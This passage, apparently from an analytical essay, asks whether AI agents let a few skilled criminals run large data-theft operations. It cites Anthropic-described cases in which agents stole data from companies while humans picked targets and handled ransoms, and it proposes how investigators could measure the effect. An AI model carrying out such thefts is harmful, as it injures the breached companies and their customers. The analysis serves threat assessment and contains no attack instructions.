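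These findings are consistent if agents mostly multiply what a capable person can do and give novices a smaller, less reliable gain. A state team would then lose some of its advantage in staff but keep more of its advantage in knowledge. It would also keep its patience, money and protection from arrest, which a model can't supply. CyberScoop's version is too strong for the evidence, but a narrower claim is very plausible: a few skilled people can now run operations that used to need a larger team.

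To test that claim properly, investigators would have to count attacks instead of selecting striking ones. Companies that respond to break-ins could record how many attackers and victims each case involved and the time from entry to theft, then compare the results with cases from before 2025. If agents have changed what small groups can do, the number of victims per attacker should have risen sharply, and more of the attacks should come from groups new to investigators. If AI only helps established criminals work faster, groups they already know should account for most of the increase.

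The need for human work still limits how far a small operation can grow. In the cases Anthropic describes, humans usually chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. One person may be able to steal data from 200 companies in a week, but negotiating 200 ransoms would take much longer.
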